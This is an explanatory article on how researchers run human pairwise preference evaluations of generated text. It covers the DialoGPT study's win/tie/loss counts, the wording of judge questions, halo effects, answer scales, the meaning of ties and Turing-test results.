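# Human Pairwise Preference Evaluation of Generated Text: Judges, Answer Scales, Agreement and Significance

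## What is a pairwise preference evaluation, and what does one look like?

A pairwise preference evaluation compares two systems that write text, such as chatbots or summarisers. People see two texts for the same prompt, one from each system, and pick the better one or call it a tie. Researchers collect many of these choices and count how often each system is preferred. They may ask which text is better overall, or ask separately about particular qualities, for example which text is more relevant, more informative, or more likely to come from a human.

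### Why people have to judge

Human reading is slow and costs money. A cheaper method is to have a program score how much a system's text overlaps with a reference, which is a text that a person wrote for the same prompt. The best-known such score is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. It measures what share of the word sequences in the system's text, usually one to four words long, also occur in the reference, and it lowers the score of texts that are too short.

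But a prompt can have many good replies that share almost no words. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which someone suggests going to see a film. The reference reply declines and asks for something more active. A model's reply accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are reasonable, but the model's reply gets a BLEU score of 0.

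Liu and colleagues also checked such scores against human judgements of the same replies. On Twitter conversations, the best version of BLEU had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the human scores, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. On technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, no version had a correlation detectably above 0. The human judges were quite consistent with each other. When the researchers split them at random into two groups, the groups' scores correlated at about 0.95 on both datasets.

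An obvious fix is to use more references. Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, found that this brought automatic scores closer to human judgement. Human replies scored below the models' replies on most metrics when there was one reference, but above them when there were several. Results on newer models are less encouraging. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *RECOM*, scored five open language models on 11,528 Reddit questions against every direct human reply, a median of 14 per question. All five models scored between 21.1% and 22.6% on single-word BLEU, and their ranking changed with the version of the metric. Randomly chosen answers to other questions scored about 16.6%, so the metric could distinguish relevant answers from irrelevant ones but could barely distinguish the models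 from each other. The models may be close in quality, since three language models acting as judges also separated them only weakly. In *References Matter* (2025), a study of summaries, extra references improved the match with human judgement for systems that predate large language models, but not for newer ones.

Word overlap can still help predict which answer people prefer, if the references are very good. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers, and had strong language models write the references. With five such references, the answer with the higher BLEU score was the one users preferred 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always picking the longer answer. With a single reference from a small, weak model, the figure for BLEU fell to 60.9%, below the figure for length. Calculating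 any of these percentages required collecting human choices first, because they measure agreement with those choices.

Human judgements do not establish which reply is correct either. *EmoStance* (2026), a study of empathetic chatbot replies, treats its 800 human judgements as evidence of what people prefer, because different judges can reasonably prefer different replies.

### The basic terms

An *item* is one prompt or conversation for which each system being compared produces a text. A *judge* is a person who compares the texts; a language model doing the same job is an *LLM judge*. A *judgement* is one judge's answer to one question about one pair of texts. Each judgement is a *win*, a *loss* or a *tie* for a given system in the pair.

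A system's *win rate* is the share of judgements it wins, and it depends on how ties are treated. Suppose a system has 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses.

- With ties counted in the total, its win rate is 50%. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), a study of simulated questioning in court hearings, uses the name "strict win rate" for this.
- With each tie counted as half a win, it is 60%.
- With ties dropped, it is 62.5%. This version uses only the *decisive* judgements, as the analysis in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) does.

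None of the three is wrong, but a win rate means little until the reader knows which one it is.

In a pairwise preference evaluation, a judge says only which of two texts is better, instead of giving each text a score. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) uses both methods. Three judges rated 100 texts from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and a separate study in the paper collected preferences on 30 pairs.

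### The DialoGPT evaluation

DialoGPT is a family of conversational models that a Microsoft team released in 2019. Its largest version has 762 million parameters, and newer models surpassed it long ago. Its human evaluation is still a useful example because the design is simple, the numbers are large, and the team published the full counts.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DIALOGPT*, trained the models on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. The evaluation centred on the version with 345 million parameters. Its opponents were:

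- PersonalityChat, an older Microsoft system that the company already used in a commercial product
- the larger DialoGPT model, with 762 million parameters
- the same 345-million model with beam search, a procedure that looks for the most probable reply as a whole
- the same model with re-ranking by maximum mutual information (MMI), described below
- replies that real Reddit users had written.

MMI re-ranking is a way to avoid bland replies. The model writes 16 candidate replies, a second model estimates how well each one predicts the prompt, and the system keeps the best. A reply such as "I don't know" fits almost any prompt, so it predicts none of them well and the system rejects it. The team also compared this variant directly with the human replies, which makes six comparisons.

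The procedure went as follows:

1. The team drew 2,000 prompts at random from a test set of about 6,000 Reddit conversations. These are the items.
2. For each comparison, they paired the two systems' replies to every item.
3. They showed each pair to three crowd workers, who had to pass a qualification test first.
4. Each judge answered three questions, on relevance, informativeness and human-likeness, using a 3-point scale: one reply, neutral, or the other reply.

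With 2,000 items and three judges, each comparison should yield 6,000 judgements per question. Five of the six comparisons do, but the one with PersonalityChat has only 4,557 per question, and the team does not explain the shortfall. Since 4,557 is three times 1,519, 481 items probably dropped out of this comparison entirely. The total over all six comparisons and three questions is 103,671 judgements.

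The table shows three of the comparisons in *DialoGPT*. Wins, ties and losses are those of the system named first, and the last column leaves ties out.

| Comparison | Question | Win | Tie | Loss | Win rate, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT vs PersonalityChat | Relevance | 3,281 | 394 | 882 | 78.8% |
| | Informativeness | 3,490 | 206 | 861 | 80.2% |
| | Human-likeness | 3,462 | 196 | 899 | 79.4% |
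| DialoGPT vs human reply | Relevance | 2,671 | 513 | 2,816 | 48.7% |
| | Informativeness | 2,722 | 234 | 3,044 | 47.2% |
| | Human-likeness | 2,716 | 263 | 3,021 | 47.3% |
| DialoGPT with MMI vs human reply | Relevance | 2,871 | 522 | 2,607 | 52.4% |
| | Informativeness | 3,011 | 234 | 2,755 | 52.2% |
| | Human-likeness | 2,978 | 241 | 2,781 | 51.7% |

DialoGPT beat PersonalityChat in roughly four out of five decisive judgements on every question, and it would still lead however the ties were counted.

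DialoGPT lost narrowly to human replies. On human-likeness, judges chose the human reply 50% of the time and the model's 45%, with 4% neutral. The gap on relevance was smaller and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model "may already be close to human response quality", and their appendix calls the differences from human replies not significant. Their p-values support that only for relevance. For informativeness and human-likeness, the p-values are 0.0001 or lower, so the human lead on those two questions was small but very unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

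The MMI variant came out ahead of the human replies on human-likeness, with 2,978 wins, 241 ties and 2,781 losses. Its win rate is 49.6% if ties count in the total, 51.6% if each tie counts as half a win, and 51.7% if ties are dropped, so the handling of ties determines whether the rate is slightly below or above half. The result surprised the researchers. They attribute it to the many real replies that were erratic or relied on internet memes the judges did not know. One judge protested that the meme "I was today years old when I realized this" did not seem human-like. Each human reply was whatever one Reddit user happened to write, which is a much lower bar than a reply from a person trying to write a good one.

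The study's BLEU scores, which measure word overlap, put the three 345-million-parameter variants in the opposite order to the judges' preferences. On the test set from which the 2,000 items came, the beam-search variant scored 7.9%, the plain model 4.6% and the MMI variant 3.9%. On all three questions, the judges preferred the MMI variant to the plain model, and the plain model to the beam-search variant. The beam-search variant also had a higher BLEU score than the human replies, which scored 7.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible replies. A well-trained model tends to produce something near the middle of them all, which can be closer to the references than another individual human reply is.

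### Significance without agreement

Zhang and colleagues tested every difference for significance by randomly resampling their data 10,000 times, but they did not report how often the three judges agreed. Readers need both, because a significance test addresses whether a lead could be an accident of sampling but does not show whether the judges gave the same answer about the same pair.

The published counts for the MMI variant against human replies on human-likeness could arise if all three judges agreed on nearly every item, with about 993 items going to the model, 927 to the human and 80 tied. That would mean people can tell which reply seems more human, and the model wins slightly more often. The same counts could equally arise if every judge answered at random in those overall proportions, with two judges giving the same answer about 46% of the time. That would mean people mostly cannot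 tell which reply seems more human, and their answers favor the model only slightly across the whole set. The significance result is also less reliable if the judges agreed, because three judges who always agree provide little more evidence than one.

### The design today

Other researchers soon adopted the format. Gu, Yoo and Ha (2020), in *DialogBERT*, showed each of 200 dialogues to three judges, asked about coherence, informativeness and human-likeness, and named the answers "win", "tie" and "loss". DialoGPT, by then a baseline, won 8% of the judgements on human-likeness, lost 49% and tied 43%. In the original study, only 4% to 10% of judgements were ties. The two studies used different systems and items, but their instructions may also have affected the number of ties. Zhang and colleagues suspected that training their judges on clear-cut examples had pushed answers towards the extremes.

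The same design is still in use in 2026. In *ACTREVIEW*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) evaluated a model that writes peer-review comments on scientific papers. Two judges with peer-review experience compared its output with a rival system's on 200 items, in random order and without knowing which system wrote which text. They picked a winner or declared a tie, and the researchers counted each tie as half a win. On the overall quality of its criticisms, the model's win rate was 55.1% against GPT-5.1 and 72.8% against an older specialised system. The two judges made the same choice in 93% of cases; the DialoGPT study does not report this kind of figure. Ma and colleagues also report BLEU, but only as supporting evidence.

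Results of comparisons with human replies have changed more than the method has. In 2019, DialoGPT's results on informativeness and human-likeness were nearly identical, so one question could almost have replaced the other. The two questions had opposite winners in *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI answers with real ones from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. Its 100 judges chose which answer seemed more human-written and which they would rather like or endorse. Answers that came straight from a language model won 60.4% of 134 comparisons on preference (95% confidence interval 52.0% to 68.3%) but only 6.7% on seeming human.

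## What are judges asked about relevance, informativeness and human-likeness?

Two studies can both report on "relevance" and have asked their judges rather different questions. In *DialoGPT*, judges saw replies A and B to the same prompt and answered these three:

- **Relevance:** "which is more relevant and appropriate to the immediately preceding turn?" (A turn is one speaker's message.)
- **Informativeness:** "which is more contentful, interesting and informative?"
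- **Human-likeness:** "which is more likely to be generated by human rather than a chatbot?"

Other studies use overlapping criteria with different wording. *Conversing by Reading* (Qin, Galley and colleagues, 2019) tested a system that consults a web page before it replies. Five of the researchers also worked on DialoGPT, but this study asked judges only about relevance and informativeness. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) had crowd workers chat with two bots at once and choose between their replies at every turn.

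Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, collected human judgements to check LLM judges against them. They had five models answer 125 requests in English and 20 in each of six other languages, then paired the answers to each request in every possible way. The judges rejected 245 of the 2,450 pairs, leaving 2,205. One of 15 trained judges compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote two or three sentences to justify each judgement. A colleague then reviewed the work.

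| Study | Relevance | Informativeness | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DialoGPT* | Relevant and appropriate to the last turn | Contentful, interesting and informative | More likely to come from a human than a chatbot |
| Qin and colleagues | Related and appropriate to the conversation | Interesting and informative | Not asked |
| Smith and colleagues | Not asked | Which reply is interesting and which is boring | Which reply "sounds more human" |
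| Mikhailov and colleagues | Follows the instruction and completes the request | Not asked | More human-like, considering flow and tone |

These differences can change which system wins. A reply that fits the last message but contradicts an earlier one should do well on relevance in DialoGPT and less well under Qin's wording. An answer that stays on topic but does only half of what the user wanted is relevant in the everyday sense, but under PRIMEAPE's guidelines judges must consider the whole instruction. Some questions also combine several qualities. A joke can be interesting without being informative, and under the DialoGPT wording each judge must decide which matters more.

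### What the questions leave out

Qin and colleagues ask judges about informativeness as well as relevance because a reply such as "I don't know" may be perfectly appropriate but give no information.

A reply can also be informative and false. In a conversation about Steve Jobs, Qin and colleagues' best system replied, "So he's the CEO of Apple." The test conversations date from 2017, and Jobs died in 2011. Qin and colleagues present the reply as a success because the system took the information from the web page it was given. Neither their two questions nor the three DialoGPT questions mention truth.

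PRIMEAPE has a separate question for truthfulness. One of its requests was for the name of Chris Tucker's first film. Answer A named *House Party 3* (1994). Answer B named *Friday* (1995), then said that his debut was actually *Panther* (1995). The judge rated the answers tied on relevance, since both addressed the request, and tied on naturalness, even though B contradicts itself. The judge preferred A on truthfulness, citing a source, and on overall quality. With only the DialoGPT questions, a judge would have had no obvious place to record B's error.

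### Do judges keep the questions apart?

The DialoGPT results show little sign of it. The table shows the plain 345-million-parameter model's win rates in the three comparisons between versions of the model, calculated from the counts in *DialoGPT* with ties dropped.

| Opponent | Relevance | Informativeness | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model with MMI re-ranking | 43.5% | 43.1% | 43.4% |
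| Same model with beam search | 55.7% | 57.3% | 57.1% |
| Larger model (762 million) | 50.3% | 50.1% | 50.1% |

In each of the study's six comparisons, the results for the three questions differ by at most 1.6 percentage points. Most surprisingly, the advantage of MMI re-ranking is practically the same on all three. The team added this step to get rid of bland replies, so one might expect it to help most on informativeness.

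A likely cause is the *halo effect*, in which a judge's overall impression of something affects their answers about its particular qualities. A judge who likes reply A may mark it as more relevant, more informative and more human without considering each question separately.

There are other explanations, though. The qualities may really go together. MMI re-ranking picks replies from which a second model can predict the prompt, and such replies are probably more on topic as well as less bland. The win rates could also match if judges preferred A for relevance and B for informativeness on some items, and the reverse on others. Checking this would require the answers for each pair, but the published DialoGPT results are totals.

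In 225 of the 2,205 comparisons (10.2%) in Mikhailov and colleagues' study, the judge preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on a different criterion. Judges separated the criteria more often than this, because the count excludes pairs with a tie on one criterion and a win on another. They called 42.7% of pairs a tie on relevance but only 13.8% a tie overall, so in at least 28.9% of pairs they preferred one answer overall while finding the two equally relevant.

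One could test directly for a halo effect by changing only one quality of a text, for example by inserting a false date, and checking whether judges' answers to the other questions change. None of these four studies did this, but they offer some indirect evidence on three possible remedies.

**Separate passes.** A judge who answers only one question about a pair has no earlier answer to stay consistent with. Smith and colleagues used this method in their turn-by-turn comparisons, and the results were still fairly similar across questions. BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook AI Research, beat a version that had no training on purpose-built dialogue data in 80% of choices on preference, 81% on sounding human and 71% on interestingness. The researchers could not tell whether the judges had found the questions ambiguous or the better model was better at everything. When other judges compared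 whole conversations from the same two models, the figures were 70%, 54% and 59%, so the questions can produce different results.

**Questions shown together.** In another part of the study, workers chatted with one bot and marked each reply as engaging, human-like or interesting, with the three options shown together. This time the models' ranking depended on the question. A BlenderBot version with no minimum reply length came well ahead of the version without dialogue training on engagingness (71% against 55% of replies) but slightly behind it on interestingness (35% against 39%). Smith and colleagues suspect that seeing the questions together helped workers distinguish them, which is roughly the opposite of the argument for separate passes. However, the workers were also rating single replies instead of comparing two, so the layout may not be why the rankings differed.

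Requiring judges to write reasons for their answers about relevance should push them to find something in the text that concerns relevance. Writing reasons is slow, though, and PRIMEAPE judges spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair. The judges were also told to consider each criterion independently, so the study cannot show how much the written reasons contributed.

Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve LLM judges with the five questions asked together or separately, and with or without reasons. They scored how well an LLM judge reproduced the human answers, giving equal weight to A, B and tie. Asking the questions separately lowered the score by 0.2 points without reasons and by 3.0 points with them. Giving reasons raised the score by 1.4 points when the questions were asked together and lowered it by 1.5 points when they were asked separately. These results are weak evidence about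 halos, partly because the human judges had all five questions on one form. If the human answers contain a halo, an LLM judge with the same halo would score better.

A reason can also be an after-the-fact defence of a choice. When an LLM judge disagreed with the human judge, people who read only the LLM's written reason could still work out its verdict 87% of the time. Human judges can presumably also justify their choices after making them.

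### Human-likeness is a guess about origin

The DialoGPT question on human-likeness is about where a reply came from. It has a correct answer only if a human wrote exactly one of the two replies, so there was no correct answer in the four of six comparisons where machines wrote both. In PRIMEAPE, machines wrote every answer, so "human-like" could only refer to style.

When one reply really is human, judges have to rely on their own idea of how people and chatbots write. The judge who protested about the "today years old" meme was objecting to a phrase a real person had used. The judges' training may have made this worse, because *DialoGPT* took its clear-cut training examples from human replies and from replies by PersonalityChat, the older Microsoft system. Judges may have learned to recognise that chatbot's faults, which not every chatbot shares. These conditions make it less strange that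 the MMI variant narrowly beat real people on this question.

In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge answers much the same question through live conversation. In the three-party version, the judge chats with a person and a machine and then says which is the person, which is a pairwise comparison with no tie option. In the two-party version, the judge chats with only one partner and must decide whether it is a person or a machine.

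Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the three-party version in 2025. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Both models were told to play a character and performed much worse without those instructions. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* describes the character as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and modern slang. In 2019, by contrast, internet slang had made a real person seem like a machine to at least one judge.

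*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that, by the logic of the test, a machine should never win more than 50% of the time. Judges who cannot tell it from a person would be guessing, and would pick it about half the time. GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% means that the judges did notice a difference between the model and the real people, but mistook the model for the human because it fitted their idea of a human better.

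Other tests have given mixed results:

- In an online game, more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. They were right in 68% of games overall but only 60% of games against bots, according to *Who are you?* (2026).
- In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a test in Finnish, judges ended 36 games with 17 correct verdicts, 16 wrong ones and 3 undecided. The researchers had expected Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder. The model met their criterion for passing, but 36 games is a small number: leaving out the undecided ones, the result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 67%.
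- In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people in group chats told humans from AI with 72% accuracy. The AI messages were on average more than three times as long as the human ones, which must have been quite a clue. The researchers used the models without any special training for the task.
- In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test with spoken dialogues, human judges were right 73% of the time. Nine AI models given the same job averaged 45%.

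Whether people can still tell a machine from a person depends on the model, its instructions, the length of its messages and the medium. A human-likeness result therefore applies to the whole set-up, and the same model can win or lose with different instructions.

Asking which text seems more human can still be useful. If one of the texts is known to be human, a win rate far from 50% in either direction means that readers can detect a difference between the system and those particular people, which matters for work on impersonation and for systems that play characters. The answers can also reflect stylistic habits that readers associate with AI, and judges' written reasons may help identify them. But the question is a poor substitute for one about quality. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, people preferred the AI answers more often than not but seldom judged them more human.

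### Choosing the wording by agreement

Most studies do not report how they chose their questions. Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, tried to choose theirs by experiment. Their judges read two complete conversations side by side, focus on one speaker in each, and pick one of the two speakers, with no tie option.

To find good wordings, they paired a conversation between two people with one between a person and a weak, repetitive chatbot, a comparison the human speaker should clearly win. They put 13 questions to judges, collected about 20 judgements for each, and calculated the share of judges who gave the more popular answer. The table shows slightly shortened wordings for two of their four criteria.

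| Criterion | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Interestingness | If one is interesting and one is boring, who is more interesting? | 86.7% |
| | Which speaker is more interesting to talk to? | 81.5% |
| | Who would you rather talk to for fun? | 70.8% |
| | Which speaker is more boring to talk to? | 69.6% |
| Human-likeness | Which speaker sounds more human? | 76.9% |
| | Which speaker sounds more like a real person? | 76.9% |
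| | If one is human and one is a bot, which is human? | 71.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that phrasing matters and that poor phrasing can lower agreement a lot. This is plausible, but their numbers only weakly support it. With 20 judgements, one changed judgement moves the figure by 5 points, about the whole gap between asking who "sounds more human" and asking judges to guess which speaker is the bot. Even the 17-point gap on interestingness could easily be due to chance. The researchers also used only one hand-picked pair of conversations for each task, so a different pair might have produced a different winning phrasing.

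Judges would agree almost perfectly about which of two texts is longer, but that agreement would not make length a good measure of interestingness. Li and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not guarantee that judges understand a question as intended. Choosing questions for high agreement could even favour a halo effect, because if nearly everyone likes the same speaker, a vague question that invites a general impression may get more agreement than a precise one.

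*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), which introduced BlenderBot, reused the exact wording of the winning questions because Li and colleagues had optimised it for agreement. Smith and colleagues adapted the questions again two years later. Reusing a question makes results easier to compare between papers, whether or not it was the best of the 13.

### Which criteria researchers use now

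*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) tracked the criteria in papers from four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. It used language models to extract details from 14,171 papers and analysed 3,334 that dealt with text generation.

Human evaluations of dialogue systems now ask judges about fluency and informativeness far less often than they used to. Yang and colleagues think this is probably because models have improved, and asking about fluency no longer separates systems if they all write fluent, substantial replies. Coherence is now used more often, and engagingness and appropriateness are the criteria most specific to dialogue. In summarisation, judges are also asked less often about fluency and informativeness, and more often about factual errors and omissions, which the DialoGPT questions would have missed.

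The older criteria are still common in the totals for the whole period. Human judges are most often asked about fluency (806 papers), relevance (805) and factual truth (778). Informativeness is ninth (391), and neither human-likeness nor naturalness is in the top ten. LLM judges, whose use has grown quickly, are most often asked about correctness and factual truth, and neither fluency nor informativeness is in their top ten.

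For these counts, Yang and colleagues had a language model sort the 7,418 differently worded criteria they found, some of them extraction errors, into 117 categories plus one for overall quality. The model was given only each criterion's name, not its definition. It would therefore put "relevance" in the same category whether it meant relevance to the last turn, as in DialoGPT, or completing a request, as in PRIMEAPE.

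## Which answers should judges be offered, and what does a tie mean?

The DialoGPT judges could answer each question with one reply, neutral, or the other reply. Papers often call such a set of answers a Likert scale, but the scale that the psychologist Rensis Likert introduced in 1932 was a total score across several statements on one subject, usually eight or more. People marked each statement on five steps from "strongly approve" to "strongly disapprove", and Likert added up the marks. With that many statements, misreading one could not change a person's score by much.

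A single question about two texts lacks that protection and is more accurately called a *Likert-type scale*. Its answers are ordered, but the distances between them are unknown. "A much better" expresses a stronger preference than "A slightly better", but the step between them may be larger or smaller than the step from "A slightly better" to a tie.

### The designs in use

Researchers mostly choose between five sets of answers:

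- A forced choice between A and B, with no tie. The ACUTE-EVAL judges had to answer this way.
- Win, tie or loss, as in the DialoGPT evaluation.
- Five steps of agreement, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with a statement that one of the texts is better.
- Five steps of preference strength. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, judges chose between A clearly better, A slightly better, tie, B slightly better and B clearly better. They did this once for how well the stories followed the instructions and once for the quality of the writing. A seven-step version adds another degree on each side.
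- A better, B better, both good, or both bad.

*ResponseRank* (2025) describes two less common designs. In one, people move a slider between −1 and 1. In the other, they see two pairs of texts, pick the pair whose texts are easier to tell apart, and judge only that pair.

### Five steps of agreement, reported as three

Qin and colleagues, who built the system that reads a web page before replying, used the agreement design. Four crowd workers compared each pair of replies from 1,000 test conversations, rating how far they agreed that one reply was more relevant and, separately, more informative. The published table merges "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree", and combines the results for the two qualities.

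| Opponent of the best system | Best system preferred | Neutral | Opponent preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that does not see the web page | 44.2% | 26.3% | 29.6% |
| Older type of model that sees the page | 40.9% | 25.8% | 33.3% |
| Same system without extra training weight on replies close to the page | 37.7% | 27.5% | 34.8% |
| Human reply | 30.4% | 16.3% | 53.4% |

All the differences except the one in the third row are marked as statistically significant.

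Merging the steps discards how strongly people felt, and this can reverse the result. Suppose the five answers score from +2 to −2. If every win in the first row was mild and every loss was strong, the average is 0.44 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = −0.16, which favours the opponent. If every win was strong and every loss was mild, the average is 0.44 × 2 − 0.30 × 1 = +0.58. Both cases produce the same row in the table. These averages treat the steps as equally spaced, but nobody has shown that they are. Qin and colleagues must have made a similar assumption, because they describe their significant results as differences in "mean preferences".

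Agree/disagree wording can also bias the results, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, a habit survey researchers call *acquiescence*. If the statement always names the same system as better, acquiescence inflates that system's win rate. Qin and colleagues showed the replies in random order. If the statement followed that order, the extra agreement would have fallen on both systems about equally, pulling the win rate towards 50%.

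"Disagree" is also ambiguous. A judge who finds two replies equally good can truthfully disagree that A is better, and the merged table then shows that tie as a loss for A. Answers that name the texts, such as "A is better" and "B is better", avoid both problems.

### Is it worth asking how much better?

If slight preferences are mostly noise, a study that counts them the same as strong ones mixes good evidence with bad. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this. Its participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where one answer drew on personal information about them and the other did not. They chose from a five-point scale that ran from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". After filtering, the study had 821 judgements from 87 people, of which 148 (18%) were ties.

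Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of their pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. When they had first said "much better", they preferred the same answer again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%). When they had said "slightly better", they did so in 17 of 29 (58.6%). This difference is in the expected direction, but it comes from only 75 pairs and ten people, and a gap this wide would appear about one time in six even if both kinds of preference were equally stable. Some participants may also have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

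Because of this result, the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" judgements, which made up 291 of the 673 decisive ones. They could not have done this with a win/tie/loss design, which records slight and strong preferences the same way.

Judges use finer steps differently. One judge's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", and some people avoid the ends of any scale. So strength ratings are probably safest for comparing answers from the same judge. There is still little reason to withhold the counts for all five steps, since readers can merge them themselves but can't recover them from merged totals.

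### Both good or both bad

Neither a plain tie nor a win shows whether the judge liked either text. Food researchers have the same problem. *Consumer Perceptions and Acceptability of Traditional Dishes Prepared with Provitamin A-Biofortified Maize* notes that someone may prefer one of two dishes while disliking both. So the study also had people rate each dish on its own, using a row of five faces.

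An easier remedy is to split the tie into two answers. In *CausalScore*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) let judges choose one reply or say that both were good or both were bad. A winning reply got one point and a losing reply got none. "Both are good" gave each reply a point, and "both are bad" gave neither a point.

In one of their examples, a caller phoning about a flat asks what the rent is. Three judges compared every pair of four possible replies for relevance, making 18 judgements. Choosing a winner adds one point to the total, "both are good" adds two, and "both are bad" adds none. The human reply got 9 points, the maximum, a chatbot's "I don't know yet, but it's a lot of money" got 8, and the other two replies got 7 and 2. These scores add up to 26, so judges must have chosen "both are good" at least eight times. If a tie simply gave each side half a point, the total would always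 be 18, and nobody could tell that most of these replies had satisfied the judges.

When both texts are good but one is a little better, this design makes judges choose between reporting the quality and reporting the difference. *BigCodeArena*, a site where people compare programs written by two models, offers the answers "Tie" and "Both Bad". *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* discards votes for both when it analyses the site's data, so the distinction is lost again.

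### What judges mean by a tie

A judge who answers "tie" may think the two texts are equally good. The texts may also differ in a way that this judge cannot see, such as a wrong date in one of them. Or the judge may be tired, unsure or unwilling to commit, and choose a tie as the quickest way to move on.

Instructions sometimes merge these meanings. A prompt for an LLM judge in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) calls for a tie if the outputs are of equal quality or if the model is unable to decide. Mikhailov and colleagues partly separated the two meanings in PRIMEAPE by offering "I am not sure" as well as "Tie" and by letting judges reject pairs they did not feel confident about. But the shortened guidelines printed in the paper never define a tie, and the tie rates suggest that judges interpreted it differently.

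| Language | Pairs | Relevance | Naturalness | Truthfulness | Safety | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,242 | 52.4% | 46.5% | 85.7% | 96.0% | 13.8% |
| Norwegian | 174 | 64.9% | 24.7% | 69.0% | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Urdu | 200 | 41.5% | 41.0% | 43.5% | 99.0% | 33.5% |
| Yoruba | 200 | 23.0% | 15.5% | 28.0% | 92.5% | 16.5% |
| Spanish | 86 | 29.1% | 12.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 5.8% |
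| French | 103 | 4.9% | 95.1% | 89.3% | 99.0% | 4.9% |
| Hindi | 200 | 9.5% | 2.5% | 46.0% | 85.5% | 2.0% |
| All | 2,205 | 42.7% | 38.4% | 72.4% | 94.6% | 13.8% |

The 94.6% of safety comparisons that ended in ties are probably real ties, because many of the requests were about things like how polar bears keep warm, and neither answer was likely to harm anyone. Judges recorded few ties for overall quality, presumably because any difference between two answers can tip that judgement.

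The tie rates for naturalness are much stranger, at 2.5% in Hindi and 95.1% in French. Some of this gap could be real, since the same five models answered nearly the same 20 requests in both languages, and they may all write equally smooth French but differ in how well they write Hindi. But Spanish would then be expected to have a rate close to that of French, and its rate is 12.8%. The French judges also did not favor ties in general, as they gave only 4.9% on relevance.

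More likely, some judges treated naturalness as a test that both answers could pass, while others looked for the more natural of the two. The English example about Chris Tucker's first film hints at this. The judge explained the tie on naturalness by saying that both answers sounded human-like, which judges each answer separately instead of comparing them. PRIMEAPE had 15 judges for seven languages and one judge per pair, so a few people's habits could determine the tie rate for a whole language.

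Mikhailov and colleagues warn against attributing such gaps to language alone, because the subsets also differ in size, tasks and models. Rejections also complicate the comparison, since 211 of the 245 rejected pairs were in French or Spanish, and these made up more than half of all the pairs in those two languages. Judges of other languages may have marked similar pairs as ties.

These habits also affect how good an LLM judge seems. The twelve LLM judges in the study chose ties far less often than the people did. In 57% of the cases where the five best LLM judges all gave the same answer and the human judge gave another, the LLM judges picked a winner and the person chose a tie. If that person used "tie" to mean "both are fine", the LLM judges may not have been wrong.

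### Do ties show that two systems are close?

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found that ties were more common between closely matched models. It looked at pairs of models on Chatbot Arena that had at least 200 decisive judgements each. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all pairs and 21.1% among pairs whose win rate, excluding ties, was within 10 percentage points of one half. Across all pairs, the tie rate had a correlation of −0.575 with the preference margin, the distance of the win rate from one half.

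Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three other sets of Arena votes, in which 30% to 40% were draws, and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Chatbot Arena gives each model a rating, much as in chess. In 106,000 votes on text models, draws were about equally common whether the two ratings were close or far apart. They were slightly rarer only in the most unequal tenth of match-ups.

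The user's question mattered more. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 of the questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. This makes sense, because a mediocre model and an excellent one will both say Paris if someone asks for the capital of France.

They also tried leaving draws out of the ratings. A draw normally pulls the two models' ratings together. Ratings computed without draws predicted later votes slightly better, by 0.5% to 3.0% in relative terms depending on the rating system, even though those votes included draws.

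Differences in the data may explain part of the disagreement. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* includes many uneven pairs, with a median margin of 32 points, or an 82% win rate. If Tang and colleagues' models were more alike, closeness varied less between pairs, and any link with ties would be harder to see. The tie rates are also so far apart that the two analyses may not have counted the same answers as ties. Qin and colleagues' results could support either view. Neutral answers stayed between 26% and 28% against all three machine opponents, even though the margins differed. They fell to 16% against human replies, where the margin was widest.

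A high tie rate is therefore weak evidence that two systems are equally good, because the prompts may have been too easy to reveal a difference. Harder prompts could test this.

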